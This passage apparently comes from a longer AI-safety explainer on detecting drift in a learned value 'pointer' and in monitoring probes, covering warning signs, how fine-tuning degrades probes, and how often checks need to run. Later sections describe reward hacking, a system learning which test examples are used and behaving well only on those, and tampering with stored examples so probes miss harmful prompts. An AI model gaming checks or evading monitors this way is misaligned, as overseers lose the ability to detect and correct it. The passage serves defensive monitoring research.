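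The second sign is that the assessors disagree in new ways. One might rate a plan as helpful while another predicts that somebody will get hurt. Some disagreement is normal, since surgery, for example, is both helpful and painful, so the monitor would have to learn the usual pattern first. This sign is the most likely to catch pointer drift, because one assessor can shift while the others stay in place, but it fails when they all read the same layer and that layer has shifted.

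The third is a reward prediction error that flips between positive and negative while the system considers different aspects of one plan. This error is the difference between how good something turns out to be and how good the system expected it to be. Byrnes compares the flipping to feeling torn. A plan to merge people with computers might seem better than expected when the system attends to their health and worse when it attends to their independence. But if the pointer has come to track whether people look happy, the error may stay clearly on one side of zero for every aspect of a bad plan.

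The fourth sign is a world-model state with a very low prior probability given what the system has learned. This could work well the first time the system encounters a brain-computer hybrid. After years among hybrids, the world-model would no longer assign them a low probability and the sign would disappear, even if nobody had decided what flourishing means for them. The sign would also miss a rotation that moves familiar scenes of familiar people, because those scenes would still be probable.

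Byrnes offers these signs as examples and has not tested them. They are best at detecting a case that is strange to the system at the time. If the pointer drifts while the cases stay ordinary, only the second sign is likely to detect it.

### How soon a check has to come

A probe can become less accurate after very little further training of the model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that teaching a model with 3 billion weights to refuse requests, using only 256 or 512 examples, lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by roughly 0.08 to 0.10. As in Duan's tests, storing the weights with fewer bits harmed the probes much less.

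Shire and Kim fine-tuned a model on data about safe answers and looked for the worst layer after each stage. Damage was greatest at their earliest measurement, though they had predicted it would grow with the length of training. The false alarm rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target after 25 steps and 10 times after 100, so a single check at the end of training would have missed the worst period. Across all nine of their fine-tuning runs, the estimated share flagged 96 per cent of the damaged probes, while the AUC rule flagged 4 per cent.

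Neither Shire and Kim nor Duan measured how long a probe had been unreliable before a check could catch it. Shire and Kim took no measurement before step 25, and Duan tested only finished updates. As a rough estimate, if engineers check every 50 steps and an error starts at a random moment, the next check comes 25 steps later on average. If each check uses 200 fresh examples, it has an 86.6 per cent chance of finding an error that affects 1 per cent of examples, and the average delay rises to about 33 steps. If every check uses the same 200 examples, there is a 13 per cent chance that engineers never find the error.

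Engineers with many probes and few labels can predict which to check first. Duan trained a model to predict which probes would deteriorate, using only information available before anyone tests the updated network, such as the probe's layer, its original accuracy and the type of update. When only 30 per cent of the probes could be checked, choosing them by the model's ranking caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops in probe performance than simpler methods did. Duan warns that the predictions can't replace measurement.

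### Before and after the pointer steers behaviour

Before a new pointer controls anything, engineers can compare its choices among plans with the old pointer's, using test cases they choose. Fixing an error found at this stage takes some labelling and another refit.

Once the pointer steers behaviour, its own score is no longer useful evidence of whether it has drifted. Verma notes that you can't tell from a reward that a system is exploiting it, because exploitation makes the reward rise. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell. Verma lists an automatic alarm for this pattern among the tools that do not yet exist. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the frozen probe's falling scores would also have looked like progress to anyone who did not read the answers.

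The system also starts to influence the check. It chooses the situations it enters, so more and more of the cases engineers can sample score highly under the wrong pointer. If it learns which examples they use, it could behave well on those alone, and Shire and Kim say their labelled reserve works only while it stays secret. The repair can also fail if someone tampers with the stored examples. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of 1,000 stored harmless prompts with high-scoring harmful ones and then reset the cutoff using the altered set, the probes caught less than 2 per cent of harmful prompts.

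Records reduce the harm when drift is discovered late. Verma recommends logging everything the model does, along with each component of its reward, so that people can ask new questions about old runs. If engineers saved the plans a system had considered, they could score them again with a corrected pointer, estimate when the drift began and reconsider the decisions made since then, though this helps only with decisions they can still reverse.

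Engineers could run such a test on a system that learns while it acts by letting a copy do the learning, testing the copy's pointer, and only then replacing the working system with the copy. The working system would always be one round of learning behind, which may be acceptable for a system that designs solar cells over several months. But a system that has to learn something new to finish its current task could not wait for the test.
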